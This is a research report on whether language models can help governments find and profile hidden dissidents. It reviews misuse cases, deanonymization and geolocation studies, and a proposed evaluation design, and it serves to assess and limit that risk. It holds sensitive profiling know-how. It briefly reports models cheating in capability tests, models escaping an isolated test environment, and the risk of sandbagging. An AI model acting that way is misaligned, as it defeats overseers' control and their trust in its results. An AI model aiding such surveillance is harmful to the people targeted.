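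Lower costs can still change which individuals a state watches. A bureau that used to write dossiers on 50 prominent exiles might now write them on thousands of their followers. The religious affairs case may be an early example. The office once needed many teams of analysts, but one team and an AI assistant now produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets ranged from cardinals to private citizens.

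Researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats to civil society, treat this change as more important. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) analyse the cross-border cases in Anthropic's report. Transnational repression is a government's effort to intimidate and silence critics who live abroad.

*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) argues that AI can replace some of the linguists, analysts and engineers that state surveillance operations used to need. It also argues that AI can combine scattered public information to map a person's contacts, infer their political leanings, locate them and find their weaknesses. According to the paper, agencies can then turn these steps into a routine that a handful of staff oversee, and use the results to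 support physical surveillance, coercion or the recruitment of informants. The paper adds that Anthropic's report doesn't show that any of this reconnaissance led to a physical attack.

Klein describes which groups governments pursue, and the Citizen Lab researchers describe how much a government can do to those groups, so they don't really disagree about the facts. Neither account requires a model to be good at finding people who hide their views. An exile who runs a protest account has already stated their politics, and the agency mainly needs to know where they live and whom they know.

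The researchers want AI companies to look for combinations of activity, such as monitoring social media together with locating people, profiling their vulnerabilities and inferring their political leanings. This seems more promising than searching for obvious words like "dissident", because each task alone can look innocent. A marketing firm might ask about customers' politics, but would rarely also ask who has relatives in a particular region and is short of money.

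The researchers also want companies to warn whole affected communities, in those communities' languages, because notifying only users could miss the people being surveilled. Google and Apple already notify their own users about state-backed attacks, but a person whose posts a police officer pastes into a chatbot may have no account with the company that runs it. The summary reports no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI as of November 8, 2026.

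### What a company can and can't see

Nearly all the detailed evidence about language models in these cases comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't examine the accounts or conversations. Some attributions are also uncertain. For example, Anthropic has only low confidence that the operator in the Syrian case was a contractor for Chinese state security. It also describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found, so they aren't a representative sample of misuse.

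Other companies have published less that is relevant to political inference. The Week's *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents* covers a report on misuse of OpenAI's chatbot. Its examples include a request, which ChatGPT refused, for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. That request has little to do with inferring anyone's unstated beliefs.

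Anthropic can also see only what happens on its own service. Klein told Axios that some operators moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. A careful intelligence service might use such models from the start, especially for intercepted messages that it wouldn't want to send to an American company. Hidden dissidents are also most likely to reveal their views in those private messages. The lack of a confirmed search for hidden dissidents in Anthropic's report is therefore only weak evidence that no government is attempting one.

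The surveillance cases Anthropic reported involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Fable or Mythos. These models could sort and summarise what outspoken people had written. The cases don't show whether a stronger model would do better on people who say little, because none of the operators is known to have checked the models' answers.

A leaked evaluation by a security service would be much better evidence, provided the labels for people's beliefs came from something other than the service's own suspicions. Arrest records wouldn't be enough. In Xinjiang, officials confirmed most of the platform's flags by detaining the people flagged, so a model trained on those outcomes would learn to predict detention rather than political belief.

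## Simulated investigations used as evaluations

In the published test that most resembles a police search for dissidents, Anthropic had AI models read generated social media posts from two fictional protest movements, work out which accounts belonged to the same person, and sort people by their value to an investigation. The best model took about 11 minutes to go through material that would take a person two and a half hours to read. But the models didn't have to infer concealed beliefs, and generated posts may contain clues that real people wouldn't leave. Studies of real posts give firmer evidence that models can locate some writers and identify the owners of some anonymous accounts.

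### The two protest movements

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, published its results on September 10, 2026, the same month that Anthropic reported on the misuse of Claude for surveillance.

The tests cover two steps of what intelligence agencies call targeting. To "find" someone is to identify a person of interest and learn why they matter, and to "fix" them is to locate them. The team argues that the cost of this work protects people more than secrecy does, because much of the necessary data is already online or for sale, but analysts who can search and compare it are scarce.

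For the first step, the team generated posts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook by members of protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. They made 200 tasks, of which 68 were easy, 68 medium and 64 hard. Difficulty depended on factors such as the number of accounts and how much evidence connected them. In the harder tasks, the people of interest also took more care to cover their tracks.

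The team scored both linking and sorting by F1. One way to calculate F1 for linking is to count pairs of accounts. Suppose three of six accounts are Ana's and the other three belong to three different strangers. Only three of the 15 possible pairs are matches. A model that linked two of Ana's accounts, and wrongly linked two of the strangers', would have 50% precision, 33% recall and an F1 of 0.40.

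Claude Mythos Preview was the best at linking accounts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, did about as well as the leading models on easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones. The models' scores were closer together in sorting people. Mythos Preview was again the best, Claude Sonnet 5 was the worst, and Kimi K3, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were in the middle.

A government can run Kimi K3 on its own computers, so losing access to the best American models would reduce its accuracy on these tasks only somewhat, mainly against careful people.

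The median task contained about 37,000 words. Mythos Preview took 11 minutes on average to produce a complete assessment of a task that size, and a person would need about 14 times as long just to read it. This comparison of speed doesn't show whether a trained analyst would have given better answers.

### What the sorting task measures

In the sorting task, a model decides whether each person is a target with access to useful information, a close associate who could be useful indirectly, or part of the background. These categories describe a person's role, which can differ from their beliefs. An organiser's sister may support the government and still count as a close associate. A model would be correct to put a man in the background if he hates the government but has never told anyone or joined anything.

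What people say to each other can also give a model evidence of their roles, such as who arranges meetings and who only attends them. Concealed beliefs leave much less evidence. A high score on this task would therefore suggest that a model could work out how a movement is organised from its members' messages, but not that it could find sympathisers who keep quiet.

The linking task is more relevant to dissidents who criticise the government from anonymous accounts. They have already stated their beliefs and are hiding only their names. If a model can link such an account to one in the person's real name, it can expose them without having to infer their political beliefs.

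Like precision, F1 falls as targets become rarer. A model that flags 80% of targets and 5% of everyone else has an F1 of 0.80 if 20% of people are targets, but only 0.24 if 1% are. A score from posts about a protest movement therefore doesn't apply to a whole city.

### Strengths and weaknesses of generated posts

When testers use generated posts, they know every correct answer because they chose it, they can make the task harder in controlled steps, and they don't expose real people. Newly generated posts also can't have been in a model's training data. Real data is hard to share, so Yan and colleagues had to collect and label their own Reddit posts.

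Testers can also compare a model's score with the best possible score. In Anthropic's test, the way the team generated the data very probably made it impossible to link every account correctly. A model has not failed if it misses a second account that contains no clue to its owner. The team therefore compared each model's score with a theoretical maximum, and Mythos Preview came closest.

The main weakness of simulated investigations is that the model writing the posts may include a person's politics where a real person wouldn't mention them. If the model is told that Rosa opposes the government, it may have her complain about the president while describing her lunch. A second model could then identify her as an opponent from a post in which a real person would have written only about the food.

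Experiments with simulated Americans show this kind of exaggeration. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) turned people's survey answers into descriptions and had models answer questions as those people. With full descriptions, the gap between the simulated people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party was 15 points larger than in the real survey, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" to the descriptions did not reduce political polarisation in a simulated social network.

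They suggest this happens because a survey records someone's position on an issue but not how much they care about it, while a model treats every line of a description as an instruction. They warn that even "You never talk about politics" can lead the model to bring up politics. This is a particular problem for simulating hidden dissidents, because an instruction to conceal a belief could make the model reveal it.

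Exaggeration also appears in the wording of posts. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) gave models the biography and 30 past tweets of each of 1,186 real users, then had them reply to the political tweets those users had replied to. DeepSeek's replies contained the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as the users' own replies, and some partisan hashtags, such as #MAGA, up to 10 to 15 times as often. When it imitated politically neutral users, only 13% of its replies were neutral. All these replies were to political tweets, so the distortion might be smaller in posts about cooking or football.

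Models also make more doubtful inferences about real people than about simulated ones. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model list facts about users from their conversations with chatbots. Human judges considered an additional 22% of the facts problematic when the conversations were real, though the exact figure is uncertain because the judges agreed with one another only modestly. The most common fault was overgeneralising, such as deciding that someone "is learning French" because they had asked for one translation. A model that overgeneralises in this way could record someone as disloyal because they asked one question about a protest route.

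Even a public dataset can make a model look more accurate than it is. SynthPAI, for example, pairs its texts with attributes that models can reliably infer, according to *Beyond PII* (2025).

Testers can partly check whether invented people write like real ones. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) compared the amount of personal information disclosed in generated conversations with the amount in real counselling conversations. The real conversations came without verified profiles, so they couldn't be used to measure accuracy. A similar comparison with real protesters' posts would detect invented people who say too much about themselves, though it could miss subtler clues, such as an unrealistic choice of emoji.

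Generated posts could make the task harder in other ways, because they may lack the private jokes and spelling habits that connect a real person's accounts. Anthropic acknowledges that its posts contain repetitive, artificial phrasing, and treats the results as evidence of how the models differ, not of how well any would perform in practice. Even the ranking could be slightly off if a model can more easily interpret posts written by a closely related model.

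### Locating real people

For the second step, Anthropic had models work out where 1,697 real Twitter users lived from one week of their posts. The posts came from GeoText, a public collection of tweets from 2010 with locations attached. Anthropic replaced all usernames with codes and defined "home" as the centre of the small area where a person had sent the largest share of their tweets. The models could do limited web searches.

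In a separate test, models located 6,000 photographs from Flickr without searching.

| Model | Median error from text | Median error from photos | Photos placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 20.1 km | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 20.9 km | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 21.7 km | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.4 km | 385 km | 16.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 31.3 km | 384 km | 9.9% |

The best players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people locate street scenes, have a median error of 151 km. The comparison with the photo results is rough because the players saw different images and could look around the scene.

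Always guessing New York City would give a median error of 727 km on the text test, so the posts made the models' guesses much more accurate. A guess that is off by 20 km is usually in the right metropolitan area but the wrong neighbourhood. That is close enough for police to work out which local force to call, but it is weak evidence of someone's politics, because neighbourhoods in the same city can vote very differently.

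Of everyone in the test, 135 people, or 8%, were reliably placed within 1 km of home by at least one of the six models. Any single model would have placed fewer. Of the 135, 95 had mentioned something explicit, such as a street, a named venue or a student residence. The team thinks another 23 were mostly lucky guesses, in which the model chose the middle of a city and the person happened to live nearby. Only 17 people, or 1% of everyone in the test, revealed where they lived through dialect, local television, sports teams and similar hints.

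Locating people precisely therefore depended mostly on what they had nearly stated, as inferring political beliefs did on Reddit. Indirect hints are sometimes enough, as the 17 cases show.

Because GeoText had been public for 16 years, the models might have memorised it. To check, the team gave them only the codes of 185 other users and asked where those people lived. No model did better than always guessing New York. This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the list of users, but they might still recognise a tweet's wording without recognising the code attached to it. As a stronger check on the photo test, the team repeated it with pictures from after the models' training data ended and got similar results.

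The team also blocked any web search that contained a user's code or a passage copied from their posts. Such precautions are necessary because a model that looks up the answer hasn't shown that it can infer it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes cheating in every one of the institute's capability tests.

Even with these limits, the models regularly tried to identify people in order to locate them. One user had written a memorial post that included their grandmother's surname, and two models searched for family records. They found the right metropolitan area for the family but placed the user 87 to 95 km from their actual home. Anthropic suspects that models would do better with unrestricted searching and more time to build a file on each person.

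### Identifying the owners of anonymous accounts

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested account linking on real people. They took 987 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, then removed the links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. For each LinkedIn profile, a system built on several language models had to pick out the same person's forum account from about 89,000.

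The researchers reported recall at a fixed precision. The system gives each match a confidence score, and they raised the cut-off until, for example, 99% of the remaining matches were correct. At 99% precision, recall was 45.1%, with about 445 people correctly identified and four or five misidentified. An older method that used no language model to compare profiles had a recall of 0.1%.

The reliability of those matches is crucial when one could lead to an arrest, and F1 would hide it. With 99% precision and 45.1% recall, F1 is 0.62. A system with 62% precision and 62% recall has the same F1, but 38% of its matches are wrong.

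Results varied widely with the data. When the researchers matched people across film forums on Reddit using only their opinions of films, recall was 2.8% at 99% precision and 8.5% at 90%. People who write more are much easier to identify. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for people who had discussed one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had discussed at least ten.

Every person in these tests had a match. The researchers also estimated recall for cases where matches are rare, using Reddit histories split into an earlier and a later half. They report that recall would still be at least 9% at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match.

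The data can't support that last figure. To reach 90% precision at those odds, the system could wrongly match at most about one in a million people who have no match, and the test included only 5,000 such people, far too few to measure a rate that low. Even if the system made no errors on them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%.

People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile are also not trying to hide their identity, and the researchers accept that recall could be lower for people who are. They argue that the rate of wrong matches should be similar for the average person, since a cautious system should not make more wrong guesses about them. That is plausible, but a dissident who plants false details about their job or city could lead such a system to make more of them.

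High precision is also easier to reach when identifying a person than when inferring a belief. A former employer, a home town and an unusual hobby may together fit only one person, and someone can check the match. But millions of people share a political belief, and no combination of hobbies proves that a particular person holds it.

### Academic and government tests

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used both generated and real data. The 180 generated test cases were built from pairs of tables, one of them anonymous. Each table listed 10 people, and exactly one person appeared in both. When asked to find a named person in the anonymous table, Claude 4.5 succeeded in 98% of cases and GPT-5 in 85%. When asked for ordinary data analysis, with no mention of identifying anyone, Claude 4.5 still linked the person's two records in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%.

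Given 30 real, anonymised ChatGPT conversations, a model with web search made only one identification that the researchers could confirm. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, and some of the conversations may have come from the same person. Still, near-perfect scores on small, tidy tables with one guaranteed match are a poor guide to results on real conversations.

Other academic tests also concern identity. *AgentDoxx* (2026) tests whether anonymised text stays anonymous when a model can search the web. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tests whether AI companies could work out who wrote anonymous chatbot prompts, and finds that existing tools for rewriting the prompts make almost no difference. A limited search found no academic test in which a model has to find people who hide their opposition to a government.

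The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also shows no sign of such an evaluation. It summarises two years of testing in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence, and doesn't mention surveillance. The institute may have unpublished tests.

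## Designing an evaluation for finding hidden dissidents

Researchers could mostly use established methods to test how well models find hidden dissidents. They would give models a series of increasingly realistic tasks, check the models' answers against views that people report in private, and focus the scoring on false accusations. The combination would be new, and there is no fully safe way to get truthful answers from people who have good reason to hide their views.

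Existing tests of surveillance misuse mostly measure whether a model will help. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) examines whether ChatGPT will explain or help build systems such as covert microphones and biometric sensors. It also describes SocialHarmBench, which includes surveillance among its seven subjects and scores responses automatically. Neither test measures whether a model's guess about someone's beliefs is right.

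### Who is searching, and what they already have

CSIS recommends starting an evaluation by specifying the harm, the actor, the actor's existing resources and the bottleneck that the model removes. Three kinds of actor searching for dissidents seem most relevant.

| Searcher | Data | People searched | Most important result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official screening a population | Public posts | Everyone, so opponents are rare | False positive rate |
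| Contractor ranking a client's list | Posts and files from the client | A few thousand people already under suspicion | Share of opponents among the top names |
| Chatbot operator reading its own logs | Private conversations | The chatbot's users | Accuracy as conversations get longer |

Staab and colleagues defined two of these in 2023: someone who holds a collection of other people's writing, and someone who controls a chatbot and can steer its conversations. The contractor is a proposed addition, because companies already sell this kind of profiling to governments.

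The official's search is the best place to start, because volunteers can easily share their public posts. The results wouldn't transfer directly to the contractor's list of people who attended a banned vigil. That list would include journalists and relatives who resemble dissidents more than the average citizen does, so the false positive rate would probably be higher. A test of the contractor's search needs non-dissidents whose contacts and habits are similar to those of dissidents.

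To test what a chatbot operator could infer, researchers could use old conversations donated by volunteers. Testing a chatbot that secretly steers people into revealing their politics would mean deceiving them, so Staab and colleagues used simulated users. Over 224 conversations, their chatbot guessed location, age and sex correctly 59% of the time, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal these details. Frightened people may be better than simulated users at hiding such information.

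### Four tasks, from stated views to hidden ones

| Task | Text the model reads | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated views | Posts that express political opinions | The opinion expressed |
| Party | The same people's other posts, with any political opinions removed | The party they privately say they support |
| Opposition | The same edited posts | Whether they privately say they oppose the government |
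| Hidden opposition | Posts by people trying to pass as supporters | Whether they privately say they oppose the government |

This proposed ladder of tasks follows a recommendation by Shevlane and colleagues that dangerous capability evaluations cover a wide range of difficulty, so that testers can see a model approaching a dangerous level of capability before it gets there.

The steps also help explain a low score. If a model does well on stated views but badly on party, it probably depends on people saying what they think. If it can infer party but not opposition, party is a poor stand-in for opposition. If testers ran only the last task, which is closest to the real danger, and a model failed it, they couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability, the text contained no clues or the prompt was bad.

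Removing stated opinions doesn't remove every clue. When Staab and colleagues ran Reddit comments through a commercial anonymising tool, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the easiest personal attributes but only 8 points on the hardest, of which there were few. For politics, people who don't know the writer's views should remove the stated opinions, because software could miss one expressed as a joke.

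Testers also have to define opposition. A private questionnaire could ask separately whether someone disapproves of the leaders, wants a different system of government and would take part in a protest. Testers should decide which answers count as opposition before they look at the model's guesses. In the United States, opposing the president mostly means supporting the other party, so the opposition task would add little there unless it asked about the political system itself.

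For the hidden-opposition task, volunteers in a democracy could write posts as if they lived under a government that punishes its critics. In a similar exercise in *Beyond PII*, participants rewrote short texts so that a model could no longer infer a particular attribute. Supporters and opponents of the imaginary government would both try to pass as loyal, with a small bonus for success. If only the opponents had to make this effort, a model could identify them by their stiff, careful writing.

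Losing a bonus is very different from going to prison, so this exercise is only a safe stand-in for real concealment. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) accept that researchers must use such stand-ins for harmful tasks, but they want evidence that results on the safe task predict results on similar tasks. Here that would mean comparing the exercise's results with results for at least some people who really did hide their politics.

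### Where the text and the labels come from

Consenting volunteers are the best main source of data. They would share their posts and privately answer questions about their politics, as participants did in the 2017 study of American Twitter users. This is established practice for studying party and ideology. The main ethical problem is that the researchers end up with a file linking named people to political views they may not have told anyone else. In a repressive country that file would be a list of dissidents, so researchers shouldn't recruit people who live there, even though they are the people the evaluation is most concerned with.

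Exiles who hid their opposition for years before leaving could partly fill the gap by donating posts from that time, and emigrants who still support the government could donate theirs for comparison. The exiles' posts would contain real concealment, and both groups could consent to the research. But relatives at home could face reprisals if the data leaked, the posts would mention friends who never agreed to take part, and people may misremember how strongly they opposed the government at the time.

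Historical records avoid some of these risks. If a writer praised a dictator in print but cursed him in a diary, the published work is the guarded text and the diary supplies the correct answer. Diaries are better evidence than memoirs because many people have reason to exaggerate their opposition after a government falls. Secret police files are worse than either, since they record what officers suspected. Descendants may object to the use of family papers, and a model's training data may include information about famous writers. Old letters also differ from social media posts, so historical records would be useful only as a small additional check.

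Generated text puts the fewest people at risk, but it can make inference look easier than it is. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* describes one such dataset, SynthPAI. GPT-4 invented profiles, and models playing those people were told to write comments that strongly reflected the profiles without stating the attributes. GPT-4 then suggested which attributes a reader could infer, human reviewers checked the suggestions, and the final dataset kept only labels that matched the profiles.

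That procedure leaves out cases in which the clues are misleading, which could be common among people hiding their views. SynthPAI is still useful for comparing models. Its researchers tested 18 models and reached the same conclusions as the earlier work on real Reddit users, and people could barely tell its comments from real ones. In an evaluation for finding hidden dissidents, generated posts would be suitable for testing software and showing examples to the public, but not for estimating error rates.

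Researchers could also collect strangers' posts without asking permission. *StreamProfileBench* (2026), a test of how well models track people's interests, contains over 120,000 posts by more than 7,000 real users. Its licence forbids commercial profiling and trying to identify anyone, and its creators will respond to removal requests from identifiable users. Those terms may be adequate for data about hobbies, but a security service would ignore the licence and keep its copy of any posts that were later removed.

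Lermen and colleagues avoided unmasking anyone on Hacker News or Reddit who was truly anonymous. They removed links that people had made public and had models try to recover them. Researchers could similarly take people who state their politics and delete the statements. This would be an easy way to try out the party task, but it would not measure accuracy on people who keep their politics to themselves.

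### Controls

A model can score well by guessing from the writer's age, recognising the forum or remembering the test data, so a good score doesn't show that it has inferred anyone's beliefs. Each control in the table would rule out a simpler explanation or help interpret the score.

| Control | What it would show | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from age, sex, ethnicity, education and region alone | How far demographics explain the score | Common in social science, but not used in the Debate.org and Reddit test |
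| Guess from forum or topic alone | Whether the text adds anything | Forum records predicted ideology in a 2022 Reddit study |
| Pairs with the same demographics but opposed beliefs | Whether the model can tell similar people apart | Proposed here for political inference |
| Memorisation check | Whether the model has seen the answers | Used by Anthropic |
| Classifier trained on labelled posts | Whether a language model is needed | Used by Lee and colleagues |
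| Human analyst with the same text | How much the model adds to existing methods | Recommended by Vaccaro and colleagues |

The matched pairs are probably the most informative. If a model picked the opponent from 75% of random pairs but only 55% of matched pairs, most of its apparent skill would come from demographics. It could still give a government a useful rough ranking, but it would be poor at finding a dissident in a loyal neighbourhood.

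For the memorisation check, testers could adapt Anthropic's method by giving the model only a username and asking about the person's politics.

Testers should use the trained classifier's probabilities in the same way as the language model's confidence scores, so that the comparison is fair. Lee and colleagues didn't do this.

Analysts should first work without the model, using ordinary tools such as web search, and then with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing both results with those of the model working by itself. Their main measure divides the performance of people with AI by that of people without it. If analysts found 10 dissidents in a week without the model and 50 with it, the ratio would be 5. But they might have found the extra 40 by wrongly flagging many more people, so the comparison should hold both precision and working time constant. If analysts found nobody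 without the model but some dissidents with it, the ratio would be infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning of a new capability.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports that models were significantly better than people at inferring 12 private attributes from more than 500 invented profiles. An evaluation that compares models with people at finding hidden dissidents should use real posts, since models may be unusually good at interpreting text that other models wrote.

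### Scoring

Privacy researchers know that average accuracy can be misleading. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that try to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They argued for measuring how many true cases an attack finds when its false positive rate is 0.1% or lower, and found that most earlier attacks did badly on that measure. *LeakBoost* (2026) calls the focus on low false positive rates a convention in the field. It also reports a partial AUC, which covers only the range where false positives are rare.

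That still leaves out the base rate. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) recommends weighting precision by how common true cases are. This report proposes applying both ideas to political inference. The table shows precision for an invented model at two cut-offs and three base rates.

| Cut-off | 0.1% are opponents | 1% are opponents | 10% are opponents |
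|---|---|---|---|
| 30% recall, 1% false positive rate | 3% | 23% | 77% |
| 10% recall, 0.1% false positive rate | 9% | 50% | 92% |

A headline such as "99.9% of loyal people cleared" would be consistent with every figure in the second row. A report should therefore give the whole row, along with the model's recall at a fixed precision, such as 90%, for each base rate. This invented model can reach 90% precision with the stricter cut-off if a tenth of the population are opponents, but it falls well short with either cut-off at a base rate of 1%.

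Testers need a score for every person to calculate these figures. Lermen and colleagues' web-searching agent gave only one combination of precision and recall, so they couldn't trade one against the other. They also had a model rank proposed matches by comparing them in pairs, which found more people at high precision than similarity scores did. But each person's rank depended on who else was in the test, so the researchers couldn't recalculate the results for other base rates. A separate probability for each person is better for the main results.

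Testers should also check whether those probabilities are calibrated, and adjust them for each base rate.

The evaluation should let the model answer that it can't tell. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on almost all the rest. Forcing it to name someone every time would probably have added mostly wrong answers. In a search for dissidents, an abstention counts as no flag, so each dissident the model abstains on lowers its recall. Testers should record refusals separately from abstentions.

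The evaluation should report results separately by language, ethnicity and region. An overall false positive rate of 0.5% could mean 0.2% for a majority that makes up 90% of the sample and 3.2% for a minority that makes up the other 10%. Loyal members of the minority would be 16 times as likely as loyal members of the majority to be flagged as dissidents.

### How many people the test needs

A model that flags none of 100 loyal people may still flag one in 50 of the next thousand. If its true false positive rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n loyal people is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%:

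upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula for small medical trials in which nobody has a particular side effect, and the same formula applies equally to false accusations.

| Loyal people tested, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
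| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that the false-flag rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 loyal people if the model flags none of them, or about 4,750 if it flags one. A model with a true rate of 0.05% would flag none of 3,000 loyal people only 22% of the time. Testers would need around 20,000 to have about a 79% chance of showing that this model's rate is below 0.1%.

Several mistakes could make the result look better than it is:

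- Testers might choose the cut-off after seeing the results. They could always raise it until nobody loyal was flagged, so they have to set it on a separate group of volunteers.
- They might count posts instead of people. Ten posts by each of 300 people are not 3,000 independent tests, because the model may repeat the same mistake about the same person.
- They might use the standard formula for a margin of error, which gives a margin of zero when there are no errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples.

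The bound also applies separately to each group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, describes applying the same rule to subgroups of patients by age and sex. A claim that the false positive rate is below 0.1% in each of five languages would need about 3,000 loyal speakers of each, or 15,000 in total. Where that isn't possible, 300 speakers of each language can support a bound of 1%.

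Wrong labels create a more serious problem. If one in 200 people labelled loyal is secretly an opponent, a perfect model would flag that person and appear to have a false positive rate of 0.5%. Surveys of frightened people are unlikely to be accurate enough to confirm a false positive rate below 0.1%. With volunteers who are safe, researchers could interview everyone the model flagged and some people it didn't, without telling the interviewers who had been flagged.

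A low false positive rate is evidence that a model is dangerous, but failing to demonstrate one doesn't show that the model is safe. To argue that a model can't find dissidents, testers need an upper bound on its recall. If it flags none of 300 known opponents at the chosen cut-off, its recall there is probably below 1%. If it flags 60 of 200, its recall could plausibly be from 24% to 37%. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise want researchers who claim that a model adds no danger to show that any effect is too small to matter, rather than just report that they found no statistically significant effect.

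Running the model on 3,000 people would cost at most $12,000, based on the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues paid for their web-searching agent. Recruiting and interviewing those people would probably cost far more.

### Getting the model's best performance

A weak prompt could make a dangerous model look harmless. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Established practice is to try different prompts, give the model tools and, for serious risks, fine-tune it. Testers should match this effort to the searcher they have specified, because a contractor with two engineers and a month can do less than a national intelligence service.

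The evaluation needs to measure refusals separately from ability. In 2023, models from Meta and OpenAI refused none of Staab and colleagues' requests to infer personal attributes, while Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Google's may have refused some requests because the comments contained upsetting subjects, such as domestic violence. Current models may refuse more often, especially when a request mentions dissidents. The cleanest way to measure their ability is to have the developer provide a version that wasn't trained to refuse such requests. *FUSE* warns against adding knowledge scores to refusal scores, since neither determines the other.

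A model might also do badly on purpose, a risk known as sandbagging, which Vaccaro and colleagues mention. Testers could look for it by having the model infer harmless attributes, such as where people grew up, from the same posts. If the model could infer those but had become unusually bad at inferring politics, testers would have reason to investigate, although politics may simply be harder to infer.

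Every round of testing should include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can stop these models from refusing requests, and no company can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Restricting a new closed model will protect few people if the best open model does as well, so its developer's decisions matter far more if the closed model is much better.

Stronger methods also create risks. Anthropic said it wanted to be cautious about testing whether models with fewer restrictions could locate people more accurately. Shevlane and colleagues compare some cases of deliberately training dangerous models to research that makes viruses more harmful. A model fine-tuned to find dissidents would be a dangerous model of this kind, so researchers should train one only if prompting leaves an important question unanswered, and should delete it afterwards.

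### Keeping the data safe and deciding what to publish

The volunteers' answers should never be on a computer that the tested model can reach. According to CSIS, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and cheated using information they obtained from another company. A model that did the same here could expose people's secret political views. It is safer to give the model only the posts, without names or web access, and have a separate computer compare its guesses with the answers and release only totals. Removing names isn't enough by itself, because a model may be able to identify someone from their writing.

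Testing a closed model normally means sending the posts to the company that runs it. The volunteers would have to agree to that, and the company would have to agree not to keep the posts or train on them. Researchers should also set a date for deleting the records that link volunteers to their answers.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes host secure preregistration. Researchers would record their plans before collecting data and have independent experts review them, without making sensitive methods public. For this evaluation, the plan would include the definition of opposition, the cut-off and the controls.

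Earlier researchers made different choices about what to publish. Staab and colleagues warned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in advance, then released their code and prompts with invented examples in place of the Reddit profiles. Lermen and colleagues withheld their matching code and processed data, and described their web-searching agent only in general terms. The second approach suits a search for dissidents better, because a mistake there can send someone to prison.

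A public report could include the type of searcher, the make-up of the sample, the results of the controls, and error rates with their uncertainty. It should leave out the prompts, the posts, any fine-tuned model and the list of words that revealed people's beliefs. That list would help the police find dissidents, though it might also help dissidents protect themselves. Keeping the test private also stops companies from training models to pass it. But outsiders can't repeat a private test, so an independent institute should rerun it before anyone relies on the result.

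### Does the test build the tool it warns about?

This evaluation would produce the accurate labels, tested prompts, cut-off and error rate that a government now lacks for finding dissidents with a language model. A good result could also encourage governments to invest in the method. Shevlane and colleagues cite the saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

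Lermen and colleagues defend publishing their work by saying that moderately skilled attackers can already do what they did, and that people need to know about the threat while such attacks still take some effort. This argument is weaker for an evaluation of finding hidden dissidents, because nobody has shown that a model can find them, whereas Lermen and colleagues knew that their method could identify people. A security service might learn something new from a positive result.

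A security service can start arresting people without a proper evaluation. Xinjiang's police platform flagged thousands of people for detention without any known test of its accuracy. If governments will use these systems anyway, not knowing how accurate they are mainly hurts the companies and activists who could respond. A developer might refuse more requests or watch for accounts that profile large numbers of people. Activist groups could tell members whether posts about cooking or music are risky.

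The danger that an evaluation will help police find dissidents depends heavily on how realistic the test is. A cut-off tuned on American volunteers would be of limited use to police in Belarus, but researchers would learn little from it about the risk to Belarusians. Both groups would learn more from a test that used Belarusian exiles' posts, and no design completely avoids this trade-off.

Researchers can limit the risk by working in stages. They could start by testing whether a model can infer stated views and party, since governments would learn little from the results that isn't already in published work. They would test for opposition to the government only if the model could tell apart people with the same demographics but different politics, and for real concealment only if it could also identify opponents who weren't hiding. An independent review board should approve each stage and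 have the power to stop the work.

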